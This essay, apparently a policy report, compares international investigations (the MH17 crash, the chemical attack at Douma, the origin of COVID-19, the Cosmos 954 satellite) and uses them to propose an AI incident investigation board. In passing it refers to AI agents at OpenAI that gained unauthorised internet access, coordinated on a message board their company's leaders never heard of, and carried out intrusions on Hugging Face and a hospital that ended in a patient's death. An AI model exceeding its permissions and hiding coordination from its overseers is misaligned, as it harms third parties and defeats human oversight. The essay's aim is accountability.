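The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the rules for air accident investigations in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). ICAO does not normally take part in investigations, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, so national authorities conduct them.

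Suppose an airliner crashes in Kenya. An American company designed and built it, its owner registered it in Ireland, and a Spanish airline leases it. Kenya must protect the wreckage and notify the other three countries and ICAO as soon as possible, even if some details are missing. It must also open an investigation, run by an authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and has unrestricted access to the evidence.

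Kenya may delegate the investigation to another country or to a regional organisation. If it does neither, Ireland may ask in writing to take over, followed by Spain and then the United States. If Kenya does not answer within 30 days, the country that asked should investigate with whatever information it has, but this does not give it a right to enter the crash site.

Ireland, Spain and the United States may each appoint an accredited representative, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives may examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about the cause. Countries involved only because their citizens died in the crash have fewer rights. Each may send an expert to visit the site and get updates on the investigation, but the expert sees only facts that Kenya has approved for public release.

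Kenya must send a preliminary report to the countries involved within 30 days. It later sends them a draft of the final report and allows 30 days for comments, or 60 on request. It must either work the substance of the comments into the report or, if the commenting country prefers, append them. Kenya should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. Otherwise it must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what action it will take, or to explain why it will take none.

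The same system covers near misses, which the Annex calls serious incidents. They differ from accidents "only in the result". The country where a serious incident happens must investigate it if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. If that country does not know about the incident, the country where the aircraft is registered or the airline's home country must inform it.

States may depart from much of the Annex if they inform ICAO. But the Convention itself requires them to open an inquiry into a fatal crash of a foreign aircraft, admit observers from the country of registration and share the findings.

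### Why investigators do not assign blame

Under the Annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts and regulators may decide who was at fault, but only in separate proceedings.

The country that investigates must also protect certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and the investigators' opinions. It may release them for purposes other than the investigation only if an authority it has designated, such as a court, decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to this and future investigations. Before a record can be used in a trial, the authority must be satisfied that the trial cannot settle an important disputed fact without it. The authority should also consider whether the record suggests gross negligence or criminal intent. Even if the authority approves a release, the country must not make the cockpit audio public.

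ICAO justifies this protection by arguing that pilots and mechanics may stop cooperating if they expect prosecutors to use their words against them. Investigators would then miss faults that could cause another crash.

The protection has limits, since the final report is public and ICAO only recommends that states consider restricting its use as evidence of fault. Investigators who suspect an attack must immediately inform the security authorities of the countries concerned, though the Annex does not require them to stop their own work.

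### What the MH17 investigators established

MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when a missile hit it over an area where Ukraine was fighting pro-Russian separatists. All 298 people on board died, including 193 Dutch passengers. Ukraine opened the investigation and within days delegated it to the Dutch Safety Board, under written agreements described in the Board's report, *Crash MH17, 17 July 2014*.

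The Dutch Safety Board's *MH17 Crash* shows how the investigators identified the weapon. Both flight recorders stopped abruptly at the same moment. The last 20 milliseconds of cockpit audio contained a sound wave from outside the aircraft, above and to the left of the cockpit. The wreckage and the bodies of three crew members contained steel fragments, some shaped like cubes and others like bow ties, which matched one type of warhead. Paint on two other fragments matched the paint on missile parts found on the ground. The investigators ruled out a bomb on board and an attack by another aircraft, and concluded that the missile was fired by a Buk, a Russian-made surface-to-air missile system.

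Investigators calculated that the missile came from within an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. The Dutch Safety Board stated that finding the exact launch site would need further forensic work outside its mandate. Its final report, published in October 2015, did not specify who had launched the missile, and Reuters' *Flight MH17 shot down over Ukraine by Russian-built Buk missile* noted that the Board had no power to address responsibility.

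The investigators could not get all the radar data they wanted. Ukraine said its primary radar, which detects objects by bouncing radio waves off them, had not been active. Russian air traffic control supplied a video of its radar screen but said it had not stored the raw data, because the crash happened outside Russia. In September 2016, almost a year after the Board's report, Russia's defence ministry announced that it had found raw radar data. The Annex requires every state to give investigators any relevant information it has on request, but investigators cannot search a foreign government's archives to check whether it has complied.

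The Board did not blame anyone for the missile, but it found faults that others could correct. It concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace before the crash. On the day of the crash, 160 airliners flew through the airspace before it closed. The Board also urged governments and airlines to exchange more information about conflict zones.

### From the missile to those responsible

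The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a Joint Investigation Team to gather evidence for a criminal trial. The team examined the suspected missile parts, and the Dutch Safety Board withheld some images of them to avoid impeding the team's investigation. The team also used intercepted telephone calls, photographs and videos. In 2016 it placed the launch site in farmland that separatists had controlled, and in 2018 it traced the missile system to a Russian army brigade.

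Malaysia asked the UN Security Council in July 2015 to create an international criminal tribunal, which could have required every state to cooperate. Eleven of the Council's 15 members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the proposal.

The case went to a Dutch court instead. In November 2022 the court sentenced three men, including the former separatist commander Igor Girkin, to life in prison and acquitted a fourth for lack of evidence. It had tried all four in their absence and could not make Russia hand over anyone it convicted. The court found that the three had helped to deploy the Buk, though they had not fired the missile. The judges accepted that the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but they still convicted the three of murder because the men were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot down any aircraft.

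The Dutch judges found that Russia controlled the separatist group under the "overall control" test, the looser of the two tests described in the section on the Medicare breach. They used this finding to decide that the conflict was international, not to hold Russia responsible, because only individuals were on trial.

Two international bodies ruled on Russia's responsibility as a state in 2025. Australia and the Netherlands had brought a case in March 2022 before the ICAO Council, which consists of representatives of 36 member states. ICAO announced on 12 May 2025 that the Council had found Russia in breach of Article 3 *bis* of the Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states.

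In July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. It found Russia answerable for both the separatists and its own soldiers, so it did not need to determine who had fired the missile. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) describes the two rulings as major steps towards accountability. Russia recognises neither ruling, according to Коммерсантъ's *МИД России*.

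| Proceeding | Question | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Safety Board, 2014–2015 | What destroyed the aircraft? | No legal standard; the only explanation that fitted all the technical evidence | A Buk missile; no culprit named |
| Joint Investigation Team, from 2014 | Whom could prosecutors charge? | Enough evidence to prosecute | Four men charged in 2019 |
| Proposed UN tribunal, 2015 | Who was criminally responsible? | Never applied | Vetoed by Russia |
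| Dutch court, 2020–2022 | Were the four men guilty? | Criminal proof, roughly equivalent to beyond reasonable doubt | Three convictions, one acquittal |
| ICAO Council, 2022–2025 | Did Russia break the rule on civil aircraft? | Claims "well founded in fact and in law" | Breach found; Russia has appealed |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2025 | Did Russia violate human rights? | Beyond reasonable doubt, which the court may infer from strong and consistent evidence | Russia responsible |

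### Russia's appeal

Russia appealed against the ICAO Council's decision to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. AP (2025) reported that Russia contests the decision "on all grounds", including jurisdiction, the facts and the procedure. According to The Sun, Russia argues, among other things, that the Council wrongly applied the Convention to an armed conflict. If the judges agree, they could overturn the decision without settling who fired the missile.

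Russia also objects to who decided the case and on what evidence. In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation — Russian diplomat*, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, complains that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. That is true, and a weakness of the procedure. She also accuses the Council of simply accepting investigations by hostile countries. Russia could have contested that evidence, but it left the proceedings in 2024.

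Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026. According to РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026), the Netherlands and Australia reply next, and a long oral stage follows. Zakharova said in November that the Council's decision was frozen during the appeal, as ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports. The Convention supports her, because an appeal suspends Council decisions of this kind. The Council's demand that Russia negotiate with Australia and the Netherlands over reparations is therefore also on hold.

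The outcome of the appeal is hard to predict. Opinio Juris' *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (2025) explains that earlier appeals from the ICAO Council concerned only preliminary objections. In this one, the judges may have to review how the Council assessed the evidence.

The International Court of Justice has not yet ruled on who destroyed the aircraft. In 2024, in a separate case that Ukraine had brought against Russia under the treaty on financing terrorism, the court held that the treaty did not cover supplying weapons. It therefore did not need to decide whether Russia was involved, although Kommersant reports that it rejected accusations about MH17.

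### The same roles in an AI incident

Most of the roles in Annex 13 have a counterpart in an AI incident, but the evidence is in different places:

| Role in aviation | Closest AI counterpart | Evidence likely to be there |
|---|---|---|
| State where the crash happens | State where the harm happens | The victim's logs and damaged systems |
| State of design or manufacture | State of the developer | Model weights, test results and often session transcripts |
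| State of the airline | State of the deployer, the business that runs the AI system | Instructions, permissions and records of the tools the system used |
| State whose air traffic services the aircraft used | State of the data centre | Machine and network logs, and records of who rented the machines |
| State of registration | None, because no state keeps a register of AI agents | None |

The transcript of an agent's session is the closest equivalent to a flight recorder. If the agent runs through the developer's own service, the developer usually holds the transcript, though the deployer may have a partial copy. If the deployer runs an open-weight model itself, it may be the only party with a transcript. A data centre may store the transcript without being able to read it. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer in the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, so it held almost all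 the records except the victims' logs.

An aircraft's recorders usually come down with the wreckage, in the country that leads the investigation. If an AI treaty also put the country where the harm happened in charge, that country often could not read the AI's transcript. Annex 13 addresses a similar problem. When a damaged aircraft lands outside the country where the accident happened, the country of registration or of the airline must hand over the flight records on request. An AI treaty could similarly oblige the developer's government to obtain the transcript and share it, but that government would need a domestic law that lets it demand the transcript.

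Since 26 November 2026 the Annex has also covered certain remotely piloted aircraft. Investigators may now examine the pilot's control station, which can be far from the crash, and its data link to the aircraft.

### The case for an AI accident investigation board

In the late 2010s the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Like an air accident authority, a board for AI could be independent of the regulator, have legal access to evidence, protect witnesses' statements, and have no power to punish.

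A legal right of access would remove the main weakness of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Protecting witnesses would help the board learn why people made their decisions. For example, OpenAI staff who knew about the agents' message board could probably explain why the leaders handling the July alert never heard of it, but they might not be candid if prosecutors could read their answers.

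Near misses are the strongest reason to create a board, because investigators can learn from them before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues cite Annex 13 as a tested model for investigating near misses without blame. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access around 26 May 2026. If a board had treated it as a serious incident, a preliminary report would have been due within 30 days, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented the attack, but someone outside the company would have examined the warning signs.

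### Objections to a board

Thousands of aircraft share a design, so a fault in one can matter to all of them. AI developers replace their models within months, so a report that took a year might describe a system nobody used any more. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. But a popular model may run in millions of identical copies, so a prompt warning could help many more users than a warning about one type of aircraft. Many lessons would also outlast the model. The failures at OpenAI included weak containment and poor communication between teams, which other developers could repeat with different models.

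Secrecy is harder to deal with. Aircraft manufacturers have trade secrets too, but they still send advisers to accident investigations, where participants may not disclose findings without permission. Theft of a model's weights would be more serious than theft of an aircraft's drawings, because the weights are the working product and the drawings are useless without a factory. Investigators could reduce the risk by examining the weights on the company's premises and taking away only the transcripts they needed.

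That precaution would not satisfy a government that distrusts the investigators. If an American agent damaged a Chinese power station, China would lead the investigation under Annex 13's model and have access to an American company's records. The United States would almost certainly refuse. The two governments could delegate the investigation to a third country, as Ukraine delegated MH17 to the Netherlands. That country should have less at stake than the Netherlands did, since Russia has used the Dutch losses to attack the findings. China could have the more limited rights that Annex 13 gives a country whose citizens died, though it might reasonably want more after an attack on its own territory.

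Deliberate attacks are rare in aviation but common on computer networks. Spies and thieves have little reason to cooperate with a no-blame investigation, and a detailed public report might teach other attackers. A board would therefore have to leave campaigns like GTG-1002 mainly to the police and intelligence agencies. On the first night of the hospital intrusion, however, nobody would know whether it was an attack. The board could start work, as air investigators do, and alert the security authorities as soon as it suspected an attack. A safety investigation can still produce useful findings after an attack. In the case of MH17, the Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon and the failure to close the airspace without naming a culprit.

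Victims may see a no-blame inquiry as a way for a company to escape punishment. The family of the patient who died would want to know who was at fault, and a board could not tell them. The best answer is a parallel criminal or civil investigation with its own powers, which Annex 13 allows. Requests for records go to the original source where possible, so a court could ask the developer for the transcript while the board kept its interviews with the developer's staff confidential.

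Parallel investigations have drawbacks. Engineers may say little to a safety investigator if the police are waiting to question them, whatever legal protections they have. The families of those on MH17 waited more than eight years for a verdict, and the court never had the convicted men in custody. But the safety investigation did not cause that delay, and combining it with the criminal investigation would not have given the Dutch court any power over Russia.

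Two teams may also want the same evidence at the same time. ICAO suggests that a court official could carry a flight recording to the laboratory to keep custody unbroken while the safety investigators read it. For an AI agent's logs, an official could watch technicians copy the files and record each file's digital fingerprint. Each team could then work from an identical copy without waiting for the other.

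## Chemical attacks in Syria and the origin of COVID-19

Ukraine wanted an investigation into the downing of MH17 and let the Netherlands lead it. Investigating is harder when the suspected state controls the evidence and must agree to let investigators in. Syria refused to admit the team investigating the 2018 chlorine attack on the city of Douma, but the team still blamed the Syrian air force. China has withheld records that might show how COVID-19 began, and almost seven years after the first cases, nobody has established where the virus came from.

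### Three bodies for Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Reports of further attacks soon followed. Many involved chlorine, which is legal to own for purifying water but illegal to use as a weapon. Three bodies investigated these reports:

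| Body | Question | Who created it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Did somebody use a chemical weapon? | The OPCW's director-general | Syria, by refusing entry |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017 | Who used it? | The UN Security Council, unanimously | Any permanent member of the Council, by vetoing its renewal |
| Investigation and Identification Team, created in 2018 | Who used it, in cases the Mechanism had not settled? | The OPCW's member states, by 82 votes to 24 | No single state, though Syria could refuse entry |

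The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together, blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia, Syria's ally, complained that investigators had not visited the site of the worst attack, and in October and November 2017 it vetoed proposals to extend the Mechanism's mandate. The Fact-Finding Mission continued, but it had no mandate to name a culprit.

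In June 2018 Britain and other governments took the question of who was responsible for the attacks to the OPCW's conference, where a two-thirds majority is enough and no country has a veto. The conference told the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators. Russia maintains that the conference exceeded its powers, and that members therefore have no duty to cooperate with the team set up to do this.

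The Identification Team reports its factual findings to the OPCW's governing bodies and the UN secretary-general, and keeps its records in a form that prosecutors can use later. It cannot convict anyone, compel anyone to provide evidence or make a final ruling that a state has broken the treaty.

### Samples and laboratories

OPCW inspectors record who holds each sample from the moment they collect or receive it. They take it to the organisation's laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff divide it and send portions to designated laboratories in member states. Each designated laboratory has passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. A government that distrusts one laboratory can compare its result with another's.

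Careful storage also lets later investigators ask new questions. The Fact-Finding Mission took a piece of copper wire from a ceiling in Douma but never had it analysed. The Identification Team later sent the wire to a forensic laboratory, which found that its green coating matched exposure to chlorine gas, not ordinary corrosion.

These procedures cannot show what happened to a sample before the OPCW received it. Someone outside the OPCW collected a piece of concrete in Douma the morning after the attack, and it reached a designated laboratory more than three months later. The Identification Team reconstructed who had held it in between, but had to rely on those people's statements and records.

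### What the team concluded about Douma

Douma was the last rebel-held town in a besieged area outside Damascus. On the evening of 7 April 2018, residents reported a gas attack on two apartment buildings, and the rebels agreed to surrender the next morning. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April, a week before OPCW inspectors entered either building. By then Russian military police were guarding the area.

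Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) summarises the cautious conclusions that the Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019. The Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It thought the chemical was likely chlorine gas and considered it possible that the gas came from two yellow cylinders found in the buildings.

The Identification Team then tried to establish who was responsible. According to its report (OPCW, 2023), Syria refused it access to the sites and did not answer an invitation to meet at a place of Syria's choosing. Syria had taken the cylinders away in 2018, promising to investigate. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them. The team therefore worked mainly from samples the Fact-Finding Mission had collected, along with satellite images, videos, records of aircraft movements and statements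 from 66 witnesses.

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the chemists looked for compounds it leaves behind. One was tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom makes the next harder to attach. Ordinary bleach can attach three, but the team found no scientific record of bleach attaching the fourth. The chemists found tetrachlorophenol on a pillowcase and in paint near one cylinder, and in concrete from the room beneath the other. Concrete from the street contained only compounds with one or two chlorine atoms, as expected if heavy gas had poured down through the building from the roof.

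In the building where people died, the only sample containing tetrachlorophenol was the piece of concrete that the OPCW had not collected itself, so a sceptic could reasonably give that result less weight. The finding that someone released chlorine gas would still hold without the concrete. The Fact-Finding Mission itself collected the pillowcase and paint from the other building. In both buildings, it also collected pine or similar wood containing two compounds that chlorine gas produces.

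The team also had to establish how the cylinders arrived. An expert simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and found that a fall from a slow aircraft at least 140 metres up could explain the damage to the roofs. Five helicopters had taken off from Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres away, shortly before or during the attack, and observers saw five over Douma at matching times.

The last step was weaker. Syria and Russia both flew that type of helicopter and had forces at Dumayr. The team blamed Syria because a Syrian unit had its own helicopters there, Syrian helicopters had dropped similar cylinders in two earlier attacks, and no conclusive information pointed to another air force. This is partly reasoning by elimination. It supports "reasonable grounds", the lowest of the standards of proof described in the first section, but a criminal court would probably want flight records or testimony from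 the crew.

The team applied the standard with some restraint. At least two sources said that Syrian officers had discussed using chlorine that evening and that a commander had requested it. The team considered the sources credible but could not corroborate their account and so did not rely on it. It concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people, but it could not establish who gave the order.

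### The leaked engineering assessment

Two months after the Fact-Finding Mission's report, a dissenting analysis by an OPCW staff member was leaked. It appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media around 13 May 2019, according to OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (2019) identifies the author as Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. SABC News quotes his view that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed". If he was right, someone had staged the scene to incriminate the Syrian government.

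Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, stood by the published report and ordered an inquiry into the leaks. *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds* reports that in February 2020 the inquiry found "deliberate and premeditated" breaches of confidentiality by two people. But the inquiry was about confidentiality, and its findings did not show whether Henderson's engineering analysis was wrong.

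A paper circulated at the United Nations (2020) summarises a dissenter's claim that by July 2018 the OPCW's investigators had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened in Douma. The OPCW had relied on three outside experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) asks why it preferred people who had never been to Douma to an inspector who had. France had bombed Syria over the attack, and *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* points out that the director-general's chief of cabinet was a French diplomat. It calls for a panel independent of the OPCW.

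The Identification Team answered Henderson in detail in 2023. He had assumed that the cylinder on the first roof would have fallen at least 500 metres, and calculated that it should have gone right through the roof. The team's experts replied that he had given no reason for that minimum. His results showed at most that the cylinder fell from lower down, as their own simulations suggested. He also argued that the second cylinder could not have fitted through the hole above it. The experts put the undamaged cylinder and its metal frame at 167.5 centimetres and the hole at 166, but estimated that the impact had shortened the assembly to about 150.

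These are good answers. The team was less convincing about why the second cylinder lay on a bed that was not directly under the hole. Its experts thought it "conceivable" that the cylinder had bounced off the floor and turned around, which shows only that its position is compatible with an air drop. But an air drop is still a much better explanation than staging. To stage the scene, people would have had to carry two assemblies weighing almost 300 kilograms up narrow stairs during heavy shelling, without leaving any evidence that the team could find. They would also have had to reproduce chemical traces that few scientists then knew about.

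The critics had a stronger case about procedure. The Fact-Finding Mission's final report did not include Henderson's assessment or explain why the OPCW rejected it, so the public first saw it through a leak and waited almost four years for a full technical reply. If the OPCW had published the dissent and its answer together in 2019, it would have been harder to portray the assessment as suppressed evidence. Air accident investigators already must include another country's objections in their report or append them.

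The detailed reply did not persuade the Syrian government, which alleged "falsification" and promised its own technical study (Syria, 2023). UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* had already reported that Arias presented the findings to the Security Council, where Russia could still veto any penalty.

### When a government must report an outbreak

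The World Health Organization (WHO) has less authority than the OPCW to investigate a suspected state. Its main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind almost every country. The regulations cover outbreaks of any origin, so a government cannot delay reporting a disease until it knows whether the cause was an animal, an accident or an attack.

Annex 2 of the Regulations gives national officials four questions:

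- Is the event's effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must always report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea of this list for the AI incidents that go straight to the international level under their criteria.

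A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause, like the one in Wuhan in December 2019, is serious and unusual, so it meets the test even before anyone identifies a virus. However, the test depends on officials answering honestly, and a government that fears travel restrictions has a reason to answer no.

WHO can use reports from journalists, doctors or other countries without waiting for the government concerned to report an outbreak. It can ask that government to confirm the reports, and the government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, WHO may tell other states what it knows when the danger justifies it.

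WHO used this right when the pandemic began. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about the pneumonia cases on a Wuhan health authority's website, and the next day WHO asked China for information. Chinese officials replied late, on 3 January. But WHO cannot enter a country, question its scientists or take samples without permission, and the Regulations set no penalty for a state that refuses.

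Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 did not change this. They created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations. They also set up a committee of member states to help with compliance, but it cannot punish anyone. The United States rejected the amendments.

### The search for the origin of COVID-19

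In May 2020 WHO's member states, including China, asked the organisation to help find the source of the virus. WHO then had to negotiate the terms of the work with the Chinese government. International experts did not arrive in Wuhan until January 2021, a year after officials closed and cleaned the Huanan seafood market, where many early patients had worked or shopped. The experts spent two of their four weeks there in quarantine.

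Seventeen international and 17 Chinese experts wrote the joint study that followed in March 2021. They considered it likely or very likely that the virus had passed from bats to people through another animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had come from a laboratory accident. But they had no mandate to audit the Wuhan laboratories, and Chinese officials gave them summaries instead of the underlying records for 174 early patients. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day of publication that the laboratory theory needed more investigation. In July 2021 China rejected a plan for a second phase that included laboratory audits.

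The investigators needed China's consent, so China could influence the scope of the study, and Chinese scientists could help word the conclusions. These scientists also had knowledge and data that outsiders lacked, so excluding them might have left the team with even less evidence.

WHO then set up a standing panel of 27 scientists, which could study existing evidence without negotiating each step with China. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), published on 27 June, contains the panel's second set of findings. The members had not seen original raw data from any source. They assessed four explanations:

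| Explanation | The panel's assessment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The virus passed from animals to people naturally | Best supported by the available science, but not proved |
| Researchers caught it in the field or a laboratory by accident | Impossible to assess without more information |
| Frozen goods brought it to a market | No new evidence to support it |
| Scientists altered the virus and it then escaped | No scientific evidence favouring this over natural change |

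The panel thought the Huanan market had played a significant role in the early spread, but it could not say whether people first caught the virus there. The virus's closest known relatives, found in bats in China and Laos, are too different from it to be its direct source. Scientists would need to trace the market's wild animals back to the farms and traders who supplied them to settle the question.

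According to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), WHO wants China to share hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. WHO has also asked several times for the health records of laboratory staff, which might show whether anyone fell ill before the first known cases.

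Like China, the United States and Germany withheld evidence. WHO requested information from both, but Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2* reports that the panel lacked access to their key intelligence reports. If either government had strong evidence of a laboratory accident, the panel could not test it. Withholding the reports also makes it easier for China to portray the accusation as political.

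Even this cautious outcome divided the panel. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth scientist resigned two weeks before publication. The remaining 23 later defended their work in a *Nature* article, which *COVID's origins* reproduces. Tedros called some disagreement "to be expected", according to Global News.

CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025) quotes China's National Health Commission as saying that the WHO panel had found no new evidence and that its conclusions did not contradict the 2021 study. The second claim is hard to accept because the 2021 study called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, while the panel said it could neither prove one nor rule it out.

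Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reports wide criticism that the panel found nothing new. The criticism is fair about the evidence, but a panel that depends on volunteered data can do little to change that. The panel did list what was missing and whom it had asked, which showed that the question remains open partly because governments have chosen not to provide the data. WHO (2025) therefore treats all the explanations as still possible.

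### Who could start an AI inquiry, and who could block it

Suppose that the hospital in the first section traces the intrusion to an AI agent abroad, and the hospital's government wants an international inquiry. If the Security Council alone could authorise one, the United States and China could each veto it. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so an inquiry would most likely concern a developer whose own government could block it.

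A majority vote would avoid the veto, as it did at the OPCW, but it cannot make the losing side cooperate. Syria and Russia rejected the OPCW's Identification Team from the beginning. If American or Chinese companies ignored an AI body, it would have no transcripts from them, which would hurt it more than Syria's refusal hurt the OPCW.

The chemical weapons treaty contains a stronger rule that states could copy for AI incidents. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspection therefore goes ahead if the Council is divided or doesn't vote, whereas the Joint Investigative Mechanism closed because the Security Council could not agree to renew it.

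But in almost 30 years, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that did so might find nothing, reveal its intelligence sources or face a retaliatory demand to inspect its own sites. An AI treaty would need a less dramatic first step, which it could model on the health rules. After a report from a hospital, security company or journalist, a secretariat could ask the developer's government to reply within a day, then warn other states if it got no useful answer.

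### Working without access

The Identification Team could investigate the Douma attack without entering the city because the Fact-Finding Mission had already been there. Syria had admitted the Mission's inspectors, whose mandate was only to determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, and their samples later helped the Identification Team attribute the attack to the Syrian air force. An AI body could similarly begin with a narrow mission to establish whether an AI agent was involved and to preserve the evidence, leaving the naming of a culprit to a separate, later investigation. However, governments that know of Syria's experience may expect the second team to use whatever the first collects, and refuse both.

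The hospital would still need the transcript to learn why the agent acted. If the transcript is missing, outsiders cannot infer its contents from satellite images or traces left in a building, so it is more like the staff health records in Wuhan than the cylinders in Douma. But a company can send a transcript electronically in minutes, so a government could cooperate without admitting foreign inspectors.

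An AI body could also adapt the use of designated laboratories. It could test several institutes in advance, then give two of them identical copies of the logs from an incident. Both copies could include records from a staged intrusion whose cause the body knew. An institute that misread those records would be less credible on the real ones. METR's investigators relied partly on one of the models involved in the attack to read the Hugging Face transcripts, and such a test would have shown how often that model gave them a wrong reading.

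### Whether to name a culprit

A body that never names culprits may get better access, but it leaves accusations to governments with their own interests. A body that names them should expect attacks on its staff, methods and funding. The Douma dispute suggests that it should publish serious internal dissent with its findings, as the cyber attribution consortium proposed in 2017 would have done. It should also not let people from governments directly involved in the dispute work on the case.

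Separating the findings as well as the teams would help an AI inquiry. If each conclusion had its own level of confidence, a weakly supported final one would not discredit the earlier ones. The Identification Team did something similar when it blamed the Syrian air force but left open who gave the order.

### What a refusal should imply

A government may refuse access to hide its guilt, or to protect military secrets, a company's product or its own pride, so refusal alone is weak evidence. Neither the Identification Team nor WHO's panel treated it as proof. The team had enough other evidence to reach a conclusion, but the panel did not and left the laboratory theory open.

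If refusal had no consequences, however, every guilty state would refuse. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice said that when one state has exclusive control of the territory where the evidence is, the victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it leaves no reasonable doubt. Judges could extend that reasoning to a transcript that only the developer's government can obtain.

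An AI treaty could go further and attach a consequence to the refusal. If a government refused to obtain a transcript, for example, the inquiry could presume that it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, unless it showed otherwise. The inquiry should not presume that the government ordered the attack, because the missing transcript might equally show an accident. Members could also suspend some of the state's privileges. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after the team blamed Syria for earlier attacks and the country failed to declare its remaining weapons. This did not make Syria cooperate, and losing a vote would probably matter even less to the United States or China.

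A change of government can end a state's refusal to cooperate with investigators. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities began admitting OPCW teams a few months later. Investigators could then look for documents and witnesses that Assad's government had kept from them. An AI developer's logs might not be kept for nearly seven years, so a treaty would have to require companies to preserve them as soon as another state reported an incident, whether or not their own government had agreed to an inquiry.

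## The crash of Cosmos 954 and liability for damage

The OPCW's findings on Douma did not entitle the families of the dead to compensation. For a few dangerous activities, states have agreed on rules that require someone to pay for damage even if nobody broke the law. Canada relied on such a rule after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell on its territory in 1978, and recovered about half of what it claimed. No comparable treaty covers AI, so victims of an AI incident have to sue under national law.

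### The satellite and the claim

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that the Soviet government gave no warning. Later on 24 January, the Soviet ambassador said that any surviving parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and would cause at most insignificant local pollution. But all except two of the fragments Canada recovered were radioactive, some lethally. Canada asked about the satellite's reactor on the day of the crash and had to repeat its questions several times before getting some answers in March and May.

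Soviet officials acknowledged that the debris was theirs, so the satellite's origin was not in dispute. Canada spent almost C$14 million finding and removing the debris over nearly nine months. The government claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as its own staff's wages.

Canada found it harder to show that it had suffered damage of the kind the treaty covers, since the debris had hurt nobody and broken nothing. It argued that radioactive fragments had damaged property by making the land unfit for use. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, explains that this argument remained doubtful until 1992, when the UN General Assembly declared that compensation should include the cost of search and clean-up. The declaration is not binding, but it carries weight in interpreting the treaty.

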